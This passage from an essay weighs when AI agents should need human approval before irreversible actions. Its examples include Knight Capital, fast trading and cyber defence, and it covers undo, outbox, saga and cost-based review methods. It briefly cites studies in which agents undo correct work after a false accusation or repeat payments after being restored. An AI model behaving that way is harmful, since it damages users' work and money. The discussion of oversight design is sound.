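This supports the view that many agents could wait for approval, but the survey asked how long people would wait for the agent, not for a reviewer. The teams accepted slow agents because the alternative was slower. Several said that an agent that takes five minutes is more than ten times as fast as a colleague. If the colleague would have needed an hour, and a reviewer takes an hour to approve the agent's answer, the job takes 65 minutes, so the agent saves the colleague some work but doesn't make the job any faster.

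The sample also leaves out projects that firms abandoned because approval would have been too slow. Jobs that tolerate delay are probably easier to give to an agent, so they may be more common among working agents than in the economy as a whole. Pan and colleagues note that many respondents probably came from their own professional networks.

Even the five real-time systems may not need to take irreversible, consequential actions. A voice agent, like a written customer service agent, can answer routine questions itself and pass refund claims to an employee.

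### The race between traders

Financial trading is the clearest case of people being forced out of a task because they are too slow. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this happens because most exchanges process orders continuously and one at a time, so the first order to arrive gets the trade.

Suppose a firm is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when public news makes them worth $10.05. Everyone sees the news at the same moment. The firm tries to withdraw its offer, and ten other firms try to buy at the old price. If all 11 messages are equally likely to arrive first, the firm has only a one in eleven chance of withdrawing in time. Otherwise it loses $50. To cover such losses, it has to offer slightly worse prices on all its trades, including those with ordinary investors.

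A firm that becomes even a microsecond faster than its rivals can win nearly every time. Its rivals then buy faster equipment to catch up, and the race starts again.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. The seller in the example would usually have time to withdraw her offer, and arriving a microsecond earlier would rarely matter. Any firms that still wanted the shares would have to compete by offering a better price.

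If they are right, high-frequency trading is weaker evidence that valuable work needs fast, irreversible actions. A firm's profit from being first comes partly at other traders' expense, so the firm needs the speed more than the public does. Their auctions would still be too fast for human approval, since nobody can review an order in a tenth of a second. But the proposal shows that the time limit comes partly from the exchange's rules. An exchange that held one auction an hour would leave time for approval, though investors might have to wait an hour to trade.

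### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Gwern cites Knight Capital's 2012 loss as an example of what can happen when trading is too fast for people to oversee. The software followed fixed rules, so the case is evidence about speed and controls, not an AI agent's judgement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes what happened.

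Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares the function had already traded, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last one. When the market opened on 1 August, new orders activated the old function on that server. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted.

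In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or about $115 a trade and $10 million a minute. Any one of those trades alone would have been a small mistake, and Knight could easily have afforded to correct it.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the fault. Before the market opened, its systems sent 97 automatic emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares build up soon after the opening. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings and did not display Knight's limits, so they had to know them already. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then developed the same fault. Human supervision did little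 good because the people in charge could not quickly understand the problem or stop the program.

Knight could not simply cancel the trades either. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that SEC chairman Mary Schapiro refused to go beyond the existing rules on mistaken trades. Under those rules, a trade could be cancelled only if its price was at least 10% away from a reference level for shares worth up to $25, or 3% for shares worth more than $50. She saw no good reason to spread Knight's losses across the market. Cancelling more trades would have helped Knight at the expense of people who had done nothing wrong.

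A person could have prevented the disaster without approving any trades. The SEC found that a second employee checking the installation could have noticed the missed server. Such a check might take a few minutes, and it wouldn't slow any trades because it happens before trading starts. When actions happen too fast for people to approve each one, a firm can still have people approve the software that takes them.

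### Intruders who move within minutes

Cyber defenders also face opponents who move faster than people can. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to another, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In a more recent case it describes, one group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

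An analyst who always responds within ten minutes would be in time for an average intruder but much too late for the fastest. Even a good team may respond more slowly at night.

Another widely quoted figure is more dramatic but covers fewer attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand over access to a second group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now often installs the second group's software itself. Google Cloud (2026) claims that this makes sorting through alerts at human speed obsolete. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports the pattern in only 9% of the year's investigations. Google and CrowdStrike also sell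 security services, so they benefit if customers believe that people are too slow.

Many intrusions last much longer. According to Kutscher, intruders stayed in a network for a median of 14 days, and 122 days in cases of espionage or North Korean workers hired under false identities. A few minutes' delay hardly matters against an intruder who has been reading emails for four months. It matters much more against ransomware, which locks a firm's files until the firm pays. Ransomware groups now also try to destroy backups, so a slow response can make repairable damage permanent.

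Many of the fastest defences can be undone. An agent can disconnect an infected laptop from the network within seconds, and an analyst can reconnect it later. The agent can suspend a stolen account and restore it once the real owner proves who she is. Suppose one alert in a hundred is real and each false alarm stops an employee from working for an hour. At $40 an hour, the 99 false alarms would cost about $4,000, while one ransomware attack could cost far more.

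Disconnecting the laptop also gives people time to decide whether to take irreversible steps, such as wiping it, so the agent can respond quickly without taking those steps itself.

But the fast response is not always easy to reverse. Disconnecting a hospital computer could interrupt a patient's treatment, and disconnecting the one that controls a furnace could ruin whatever is inside. If an agent wrongly disconnects 5,000 laptops at once, the whole firm stops work, even though someone can reconnect each of them. An attacker might trigger false alarms to cause this. The firm could let the agent disconnect up to ten ordinary laptops an hour by itself, and require approval to disconnect more than that or to disconnect any machine on a list of critical ones.

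### Where speed does require irreversible action

The agent can disconnect a laptop first and leave the harder decision until later, but not every urgent job has such a temporary step. In high-frequency trading, an agent that waits can avoid bad trades, but it also misses good ones. A firm that insists on approval has to leave high-frequency trading. It could still invest for the long term, because an investor who plans to hold shares for years can usually take a day to decide what to buy.

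A warship's crew may not have that choice. A missile that travels at the speed of sound and comes into view 20 kilometres away reaches the ship in about a minute. Many warships carry guns that can find, track and fire at such missiles automatically. Nobody can recall the shells, and nothing can make up for the mistake if the target turns out to be an airliner. Waiting can be just as irreversible, since the missile may sink the ship.

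Requiring approval may not help much when the person approving has very little time to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both its crew. The battery's software had wrongly identified the jet as an incoming missile. The soldiers operating it had very little time to question that, and not firing meant risking an attack on their own side.

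Missile defence is a real but narrow exception to the claim that a person can always take the final step. A military planner who wants to attack a building can often wait an hour, or even a week, because the building will still be there. The need for speed in missile defence therefore doesn't justify letting an agent choose targets in general. However, armed forces could create more situations in which there is too little time for human approval. If one side automates its attacks, the other may have to automate its defences, much as traders have to keep up with faster rivals.

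### Authorising a class of actions in advance

When there is no time to approve each action, a person can decide beforehand which actions to allow. The authorisation needs to state what kinds of action the agent may take, how large each one may be, how large their total may be, and when the permission ends. Another program should enforce these limits so that the agent can't change them or exceed them by mistake.

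Stockbrokers already work this way. A customer decides to buy 10,000 shares, and software divides the purchase into hundreds of smaller trades that nobody approves individually. Knight's customers had authorised 212 orders. The old function traded far more than they had asked for, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those that entered it.

American rules also required Knight to block orders automatically once they exceeded a preset total. According to the SEC, the account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, it would have lost about $140,000 if the program had stopped when the positions reached $2 million. Knight did have an automatic limit on prices, but it did not apply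 to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212. Financial Planning reports that the industry later proposed "kill switches" that exchanges could use against a firm whose software had gone wrong.

The purchasing desk could let its agent order parts from the approved list for up to $500 an order and $2,000 a day. The agent could then spend no more than $10,000 in a working week, however badly it behaved. Having a buyer check every draft doesn't guarantee such a limit, because a buyer in a hurry could approve twenty bad orders in a row.

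A spending limit keeps the firm's total loss down, but it doesn't stop pointless orders that fall within it. Suppose the agent orders spare parts for a machine the factory scrapped last week. The parts are on the approved list and cost $300, so the order goes through, whereas a buyer who had heard about the machine would have stopped it. The firm can get some of the benefit of both the limit and human review by authorising small orders in advance and having buyers check a random sample afterwards, while there is still time to cancel.

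The purchasing desk can use a limit because it can afford to lose $10,000, but no similar limit would make it acceptable to shoot down one friendly aircraft a year. Authorisation for missile defence therefore has to depend on conditions that make such a mistake very unlikely, for example that the ship is in a war zone and its commanders have closed the surrounding airspace. Even then, safety depends on whether the software can distinguish a missile from a jet, which the Patriot battery failed to do. The equivalent test at the purchasing desk is much easier, since a simple program can check whether a part number is on a list.

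Authorisations also go out of date. A buyer who approves the list in January doesn't know which machines the factory will scrap in June. Updating the list for ten minutes every morning would take her 50 minutes a week, compared with 9.6 hours to check all the standard orders. She could remove the parts for a scrapped machine the morning after, though the agent might already have ordered some on the day it was scrapped.

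## Making irreversible steps recoverable

An advance authorisation limits which actions an agent may take without asking. A firm can also change the actions themselves, so that it can repair more of the agent's mistakes. Some of these changes involve only the firm's own computers. It makes sense to try those first, because the rest need the agreement of suppliers or customers, who usually want something in return.

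### Working on a copy and previewing the effect

If an agent works on a copy, the original stays unchanged until someone replaces it. Sumner translated Bun this way. An agent can also try several approaches in separate copies and keep the best. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and running programs and lets the agent go back to any saved point or start a new branch from it. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to a saved point after dying scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. Recoverability can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer, at least when its environment is as easy to copy as a video game.

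A copy takes some computing and storage, and it goes out of date. If an agent spends three days tidying a copy of the customer database, the sales staff will have changed the original in the meantime, and someone will have to merge the two versions. A copy also leaves out the actual customers and suppliers. An agent can practise filling in orders on a copy of the ordering system, but it won't find out whether the supplier has the parts.

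When the agent has to act on the original, it can often preview the effect first. Suppose a firm asks an agent to delete accounts that nobody has used for two years, and expects about 300. A preview counts 41,000 because the agent misread the date format, so the agent stops. The preview takes seconds, but someone has to state the expected number beforehand. A preview can also change data by accident. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database request that starts with the usual command for reading data can still trigger functions that change it. Even when a preview correctly counts the emails an agent is about to send, it can't predict how people will react to them.

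### Saving the earlier state

Software can save the earlier state just before the agent changes it. *GoEX* (2024), an early design that lets people check an agent's actions afterwards, suggests keeping a copy of each email the agent deletes. Saving state now adds little time. Guo and colleagues built a system that saves the complete state after each of an agent's actions by recording only what has changed, mostly while the agent waits for its language model to respond. System-administration tasks took 1% longer and software-building tasks less than 3% longer, whereas making full copies would have added 20% and 59%.

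The system can't copy a database that another company runs, so it records the old values before each change and can write them back. It refuses any change it can't reverse this way. The prototype does this only for commands in SQL, the standard database language, and assumes nobody else is changing the same data.

At work, colleagues often do change the same data. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens then. They saved a copy of a text file, made an edit of the kind an agent would make, and in some cases made a later edit on behalf of a colleague. They then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit:

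| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Leaves the file for a person to sort out |

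The results were the same for all four versions of the file. If a firm tests its undo procedure by checking that the file matches the saved copy, the first method passes every time, even when it has destroyed someone's work.

They found a subtler fault in Git, the program most software teams use to record versions of their code. Git's documented way to undo a commit, or saved set of changes, worked for ordinary commits. But if the agent had made the commit while combining two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. A programmer who carried on from there could save the combined files without Git recording that the two lines had been joined. The undo also went wrong if a colleague had committed after the agent. Because it goes back by one commit, it removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although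 the colleague's file stayed on the disk.

In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a table that the agent had just created usually returned the database to its earlier state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained. If someone had since added a row, the deletion erased that row too, and the database then looked as it had before the agent acted. For changes to existing rows, the safest method was to restore the old value only if the row still contained what the agent had written, which left any newer value in place.

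Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose faults, and all the edits came one after another, so the tests don't show how often an undo fails in ordinary use. *EvoUndo* (2026) studied agents that modify their own supporting software. Snapshots of the parts the agent had changed recovered all 300 tasks when later changes were elsewhere, but only 159 of 300 when they were in the same place.

Going back too far also discards good work. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a second model look for the latest saved point that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. The agent keeps notes on what went wrong. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

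An undo command also gives the agent a new way to do harm. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. One remedy required the agent to find new evidence in its files that someone else could check before it reversed verified work. With this rule, all seven of the study's failure measures fell by more than half.

### Holding back the final step

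None of this helps once an action has taken effect outside the firm, so the next method is to delay such actions. Gmail's "undo send" button works because Gmail waits a few seconds before sending the message. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole job. The agent changes a shadow copy of its files, and the system holds every message or outside request in an outbox. When the job is finished, the system checks everything together and then either releases it all or discards it all.

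Checking the whole job can expose mistakes that are invisible in any one step. Suppose an agent investigating a website failure reads a log containing a password, summarises the log, and posts the summary to a staff channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they reveal the password. In 45 test jobs with problems of this kind, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect. Imitations of existing defences, which Chen and colleagues built for comparison, stopped 14. The method doesn't suit jobs where the agent needs a reply to its first message before it can write the second, because the first message is still in the outbox.

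A delay also helps only if a person or program checks for mistakes before it ends. A firm that holds every email for ten minutes but checks none of them slows its email without preventing any mistakes.

If a mistake in a change will show up only in use, a firm can release the change to a few users first. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows customers without trying it on a small group, and crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

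Suppose a firm with a million users first releases a change to 10,000 of them. If the change destroys the work of one user in 1,000, about ten people lose their work instead of 1,000. But if it harms one user in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that nobody in the first group notices anything. The firm also has to wait at each stage, and wait longer if the harm is slow to appear.

Splitting a large commitment works similarly. A firm that needs 200 brackets can order five and fit them to the machine before ordering the other 195. It will probably pay more for each of the first five and wait a week longer. Some steps, such as removing an appendix, can't be split.

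Escrow protects a buyer's payment by having a third party hold the money and pay the seller only once the goods arrive in good condition. Software can also hold a transaction open until it has been checked. *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (2019) describes a shop system that records an order as pending, tries to reserve the customer's credit, and then approves or rejects the order. An agent could create many pending orders and leave the approvals until later.

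Escrow costs the buyer a fee, and the seller has to wait for the money and trust that the buyer won't invent a complaint. More generally, giving one side time to undo a transaction delays the other. If the purchasing desk insists on a day to cancel an order for made-to-order parts, a sensible supplier won't cut any metal that day.

### Sagas: a repair for each step

If a firm can't hold a step back, it can still plan how to make up for it. Database researchers developed a general way to do this in the 1980s, for jobs that ran so long that they held up shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed breaking a long job into a series of steps that each finish separately, so that other work can go on in between. Each step T has a compensating step C. The system guarantees that either all the steps succeed or the compensating steps make up for those already done. If the fourth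 step fails, the system runs:

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

Because each step takes effect at once, other people may act on it before the job is finished. Suppose an agent books the last room in a hotel, another traveller sees that the hotel is full and books a worse one, and the agent then cancels. The cancellation frees the room but doesn't change her booking. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, compensation deliberately leaves other people's later work intact, even if the result differs from what would have happened without the original step.

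This pattern is another reason to leave an irreversible step until last, since the system can then cancel everything if an earlier step fails. If a job has two irreversible steps, the second may fail after the first has succeeded, so the firm should take the first only when it is nearly sure the second will succeed.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the pattern to AI agents. In its main example, agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. Once the traveller approves the plan, the agents book a flight, a hotel, a train, a second hotel and the flight home. If the train is full, the system cancels the affected bookings under each company's rules, and the agents replan that part of the trip. Undoing the bookings costs the sum of their cancellation fees. Booking refundable hotels before the flights would often reduce these fees, but SagaLLM books the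 flight first because the hotel dates depend on it.

The system keeps confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and the links between bookings outside the language model, because a model can lose track of what it has already done. In one test, models had to plan rides for wedding guests and were told at 1 p.m. that an accident had tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there by 12:40 under the original plan. An agent that makes this kind of mistake with bookings might cancel the wrong one or pay for one twice.

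Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they compare individual schedules and give no success rates. They ran the tests in March 2025, and newer models may forget less. More importantly, all the tests were planning puzzles in which no agent cancelled a real booking or paid a fee. The tests therefore show the value of good records but provide little evidence of how well compensation works.

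Restoring an agent from a snapshot can also cause it to repeat an action. If the snapshot dates from before a payment, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, lists such duplicates among their failures. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), several recent studies found that a restored agent can repeat external actions unless the system records which ones have already taken effect. Restoring the agent must therefore leave that record intact.

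Compensating steps can expire or cover only part of the loss. An agent that rents a hundred servers by mistake can shut them down, but the firm may still have to pay for them. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that accepts ordinary language, proposes that every online service state whether a user can undo each request, and by what deadline. A job that uses several services would then have to be undone by the earliest of their deadlines. An agent's owner can't force the services to build this.

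As a last resort, a firm can buy insurance, paying a premium that normally exceeds its average loss so that a rare mistake can't ruin it. Insurance can make an irreversible action compensable for the firm, but perhaps not for the person it harms. For example, the maker of the eye-screening system accepts liability for its results, but any money paid to a patient who lost her sight because the system missed her disease wouldn't restore it.

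### What remains irreversible

Disclosure is still the hardest problem for these methods, because they can prevent it but can't undo it. An outbox can stop an agent from emailing a salary list to the whole company, but it can't help once people have read the list.

When people have relied on what an agent did or said, some of the harm is easier to repair than the rest. A supplier who turned away another job because of an order may accept a cancellation fee, and Air Canada could pay Moffatt $812.02 in compensation. A student who turned down a university place because an agent wrongly promised her a scholarship can't easily get that year back.

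Physical changes vary in the same way. A machinist can test a design on scrap metal before cutting an expensive part, but nobody can practise on a copy of a particular patient. When customers pay for a commitment because it is final, any method that lets the firm withdraw makes the commitment worth less to them.

### How much the methods change

For work within a firm's own files, code and databases, these methods answer most of the claim that useful agents need irreversible actions. Saving a copy takes few resources, and the agent can still do the same work, provided that the undo procedure protects colleagues' later changes. Many systems still lack any way to go back. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works and found that only 27 offered one.

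Saved copies help much less when an agent deals with outsiders. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to recordings of agents at work. Saving private files before the agent changed them would have removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in ordinary runs. The recorded jobs rarely involved private files, so a programming agent would probably benefit more, but the result suggests that backups do almost nothing for an agent that mainly handles refunds and bookings. Such an agent needs refundable bookings, cancellation rights and escrow, which all depend on someone else's consent.

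At the purchasing desk, this consent may cost more than a human check. A buyer's 15-minute check of a made-to-order purchase costs $10. Suppose the supplier sells a one-day right to cancel for $60. Someone still has to read the order within the day to decide whether to cancel, so the desk pays $70 instead of $10 to place the order two hours sooner, without waiting for approval. The right to cancel is worth buying only if the firm values those two hours at more than $60.

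Ordering a sample first is more useful, because it can reveal mistakes that a buyer would miss in the draft, such as a wrong measurement in the drawing. If one drawing in 50 has such a mistake and ruins a $3,000 batch, the average loss is $60 an order. A sample that costs $50 and delays the order by a week is then hardly worth ordering. For a $30,000 batch the average loss is $600, so the desk should order the sample whether a buyer or an agent places the order.

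## Deciding which irreversible steps an agent may take alone

After the purchasing desk has bought any samples and cancellation rights that are worth their price, it still has to decide which orders the agent may place without asking. To decide, it can compare the average loss from unreviewed mistakes with the cost of a review.

### A rule for acting alone

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that someone finds the error inside the undo window, u the cost of undoing it, and L the loss if nobody finds it in time. Let c be the cost of reviewing the action first, including the delay. The agent should act alone when

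p × (du + (1 − d)L) < c

At the desk, a review costs $15 an order. The buyer's 15 minutes cost $10, and late deliveries at $180 a week, spread over 36 standard orders, add $5. With one draft in ten wrong, the agent may place standard orders alone if a wrong one costs less than $150 on average. (The earlier figure of $157 also counted the ten minutes a buyer spends on repairing a wrong draft, which this rule leaves out.)

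Suppose cancelling a wrong standard order and placing the right one takes $30 of staff time, while a wrong order that nobody notices within the day costs $400. The agent may then act alone if d, the share of errors staff notice in time, exceeds about 68%. If staff notice half the errors in time, mistakes cost an average of $21.50 per order without review, which is more than the review costs. If they notice nine in ten, the average falls to $6.70.

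The decision about standard orders therefore depends mostly on whether anyone checks them in time. The desk can test this by placing a few deliberately wrong orders and counting how many the staff catch. It should also record how long they spend checking, because that time raises the share of errors they have to catch. If a buyer spends two minutes on each order, at a cost of $1.33, that share rises from 68% to about 71%. She could also do her full 15-minute check after the agent places the order. If she catches every error before the free cancellation period ends, this costs an average of $13, made up of $10 for the check and $3 for cancellations, compared with $15 for a review beforehand.

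A made-to-order purchase has no undo window, so d is zero. If a wrong batch costs $5,000 and a review costs $15, the agent may act alone only if p is below 0.3%. At the current error rate of 10%, unreviewed mistakes would cost an average of $500 an order, far more than the review.

Many developers use a simpler rule. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent stops for approval before any irreversible action, when its confidence is too low, or when it would exceed a spending limit. This rule works even when nobody can estimate the loss, but it sends trivial actions to a person. If one in ten requests for a quote is wrong, and each mistake costs $20 to sort out, a $15 review of each request prevents an average loss of only $2.

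*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a set of actions that an agent may take under rules its owner has approved, and the required confidence never falls as an action's severity rises. The cost rule shows how quickly the required confidence should rise. If an action can't be undone and a review costs $15, the agent must be right 96.25% of the time when a mistake costs $400, and 99.7% of the time when it costs $5,000.

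### If the reviewer misses errors

The rule assumes that a review catches every error. Suppose it catches only a share s, and that people are as likely to find the remaining errors later as any others. The review then prevents only that share of the loss, so the agent should act alone when

s × p × (du + (1 − d)L) < c

If a buyer catches only six wrong drafts in ten, her review of standard orders is worth less, and the agent may place them alone once d exceeds about 41%. Poor reviews are a reason to give the agent more freedom when mistakes are cheap. With made-to-order parts, they are a reason to improve the reviews, because the mistakes this buyer missed would cost an average of $200 an order. A second $15 review that caught even half of them would save $100 an order.

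The quality of reviews also depends on how many there are. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve them by reflex. It suggests blocking some kinds of action outright, approving low-risk ones automatically, and sending only the rest to a person. Suppose a buyer who checks 40 drafts a week catches 90% of the errors, but would catch 98% if she checked only the four made-to-order ones. Missed errors in made-to-order parts would then cost $40 a week instead of $200. This is another reason to let the agent place standard orders alone, and the rule doesn't account for it because the rule is applied to each action separately.

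Mistakes can also lead to other mistakes. If the agent orders the wrong screws and records them as the right ones, its next order may be wrong too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) allows for this by letting the harm per action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If a is that share, h the harm from one unreviewed action and β a measure of how strongly errors spread, the average cost per action is

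(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review either every action or none. If they do, the best share to leave unreviewed can lie in between, at (c − h)/(2βh). In the book's example, the harm h is a third of the review cost c, so it would be best to review nothing if errors didn't spread. Because they do, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

### How long it takes to earn trust

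The desk has to estimate the agent's error rate from drafts that buyers have checked. If n drafts in a row are correct, the desk can be 95% confident that the error rate is below p when (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. Lijo used the same test to decide when a reviewer can stop checking. The table applies it to actions that nobody can undo, and adds a hypothetical case in which the firm buys a $500,000 machine once a month and spends $1,000 reviewing each purchase.

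| Action | Loss from a mistake | Error rate must be below | Clean audits needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard order, 36 a week | $400 | 3.75% | 79 | Just over two weeks |
| Made-to-order parts, four a week | $5,000 | 0.3% | About 1,000 | Nearly five years |
| Large machine, one a month | $500,000 | 0.2% | About 1,500 | About 125 years |

Even a very good agent could easily fail this test. If its true error rate on made-to-order parts were 0.1%, a third of what the rule allows, it would have a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 orders. After one mistake, the desk would need nearly 1,600 audits in total instead of 1,000. The firm would also probably replace the model several times in five years, and each model's record is only weak evidence about its replacement.

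People can come to trust an agent much faster when it does the work often and its mistakes do little harm. In Lijo's experiment with business briefs, the AI that drafted them made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. At the costs he had set, about 67 clean briefs were enough to justify dropping the review. He notes that the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 unrelated briefs would be.

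The desk could speed this up by giving the agent the roughly 1,000 requests for made-to-order parts from the past five years and comparing its drafts with what the buyers actually ordered. A program could do much of this in a few days. But old requests may not resemble next year's, and if a buyer had to check each draft by hand, the test would cost $10,000. Letting the agent place these orders alone would save at most $3,120 a year. An agent therefore takes longest to earn trust with rare, irreversible actions, and that trust is often the least useful, because reviewing a few actions a week takes little time.

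### The value of waiting

Delay can also be useful before an irreversible action. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. People can still develop the land later if they learn that it is worth little as wilderness, but they can't undo development. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, even for someone who does not mind risk. Claude Henry described the same asymmetry in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) and called it the irreversibility effect.

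The agent at the purchasing desk faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose a batch of brackets costs $5,000 and is worth $6,000 to the firm, but there is a 10% chance that the engineers will change the machine's design at next week's meeting and make the brackets worthless. If the agent orders now, the firm gains 0.9 × $6,000 − $5,000, or $400 on average. If the agent waits for the meeting and orders only if the design stays the same, the firm gains $1,000 nine times in ten, or $900 on average. Even if the delay costs $100, the firm gains $400 more on average by waiting. If the agent could cancel the order free of charge, it should order at once, because the firm would gain the same $900 on average without the delay.

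The example shows why it can be a mistake to follow the usual rule of acting as soon as the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most business investments are largely irreversible but can be delayed. According to *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, he and Avinash Dixit argue in their 1994 book that when an investment can be delayed, the usual rule holds only if the investment is also reversible. McDonald and Siegel (1982) found in simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under reasonable assumptions, it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

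Waiting is useful only if information arrives in the meantime. If an order sits in a buyer's queue for two hours, nobody learns whether the engineers will change the design, unless the buyer happens to know. An agent that reads the engineers' calendar could hold the order until after the meeting without involving a buyer. Waiting can also close off options. If the supplier has one free slot this month, a week's delay may lose it, and the desk then has to compare that loss with the loss from ordering before a design change.

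An agent can sometimes find the missing information itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares searching again with asking a person, which takes the person's time and makes the agent wait. The agent should keep searching as long as the next search's chance of success, multiplied by the full dollar cost of asking, exceeds the dollar cost of the search. If asking costs $15 and a search costs 50 cents, another search is worthwhile as long as it has more than about a 3% chance of success. Each failed search usually makes the next one less likely to succeed, so the paper's solution is to ask after a certain number of failures.

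### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An average error rate can hide large differences between orders. Suppose 95% of made-to-order purchases resemble earlier ones, and the agent gets 0.05% of those wrong and 5% of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall error rate is just under 0.3%, so the rule would let it place all of them alone. But unreviewed mistakes cost an average of $2.50 per familiar order and $250 per unfamiliar one. The agent should place the familiar orders itself and ask about the others.

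The theorems by Plaut and colleagues on avoiding catastrophe concern an agent that works this way, with a human mentor it can ask before it acts. They rest on several assumptions:

- The mentor is always available and has a fixed way of deciding, though not necessarily the best one.
- Similar situations call for similar actions. If the agent applies the mentor's advice from one situation to another, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between them.
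- The mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known set of rules that is simple enough to learn from examples.
- The agent can measure exactly how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

The agent starts with no experience, so at first it asks the mentor about nearly everything. Later, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the two situations are similar enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor would do, and remembers the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to correct what it has learned. For example, if a buyer has approved a bracket for a 40-kilogram pump, the agent might order it for a 42-kilogram pump without asking, but it would ask before ordering it for a crane.

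The agent's extra risk is guaranteed to shrink towards zero because learning limits how many wrong actions it takes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how much risk each wrong action adds. The standard for counting a situation as "close enough" to a familiar one gets stricter as the planned number of steps grows. The agent can still cause a catastrophe if the mentor would have caused one.

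Plaut and colleagues showed that the simplicity assumption is essential by constructing a case in which the possible situations fall into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in the next. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up until a catastrophe is nearly certain.

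The amount of help an agent needs depends heavily on n, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The limits on the number of questions and on total loss both grow with the number of steps T at the rate T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1, 100,000 when n is 2, and more than 530,000 when n is 10. When n is 10, the agent would need about 4 × 10²⁸ steps before the limit fell to one question per twenty steps. The added risk shrinks at about the same slow rate. These are worst-case limits for an agent that starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that giving it existing data at the start could improve them considerably.

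They also state that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because one step takes a lot of computing. The algorithm also needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The desk would have to approximate one, for example by sending a buyer every order with a new drawing, material or supplier. That rule would still miss orders that look familiar but differ in a way that matters, such as one for the same bracket for a pump that now carries acid.

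### Losses without a limit

The cost rule needs a figure for L and a precise enough estimate of the chance of a mistake. Suppose a mistake would cost $1 billion and a review costs $1,000. The agent may act alone only if the chance of a mistake is below one in a million, and showing that would take about three million audits with no mistakes found. Without those audits, the firm has to guess, and the decision depends on its guess. If it guesses one in 100,000, the average loss is $10,000 an action and a review is required, but if it guesses one in ten million, the average loss is $100 and the agent may act alone.

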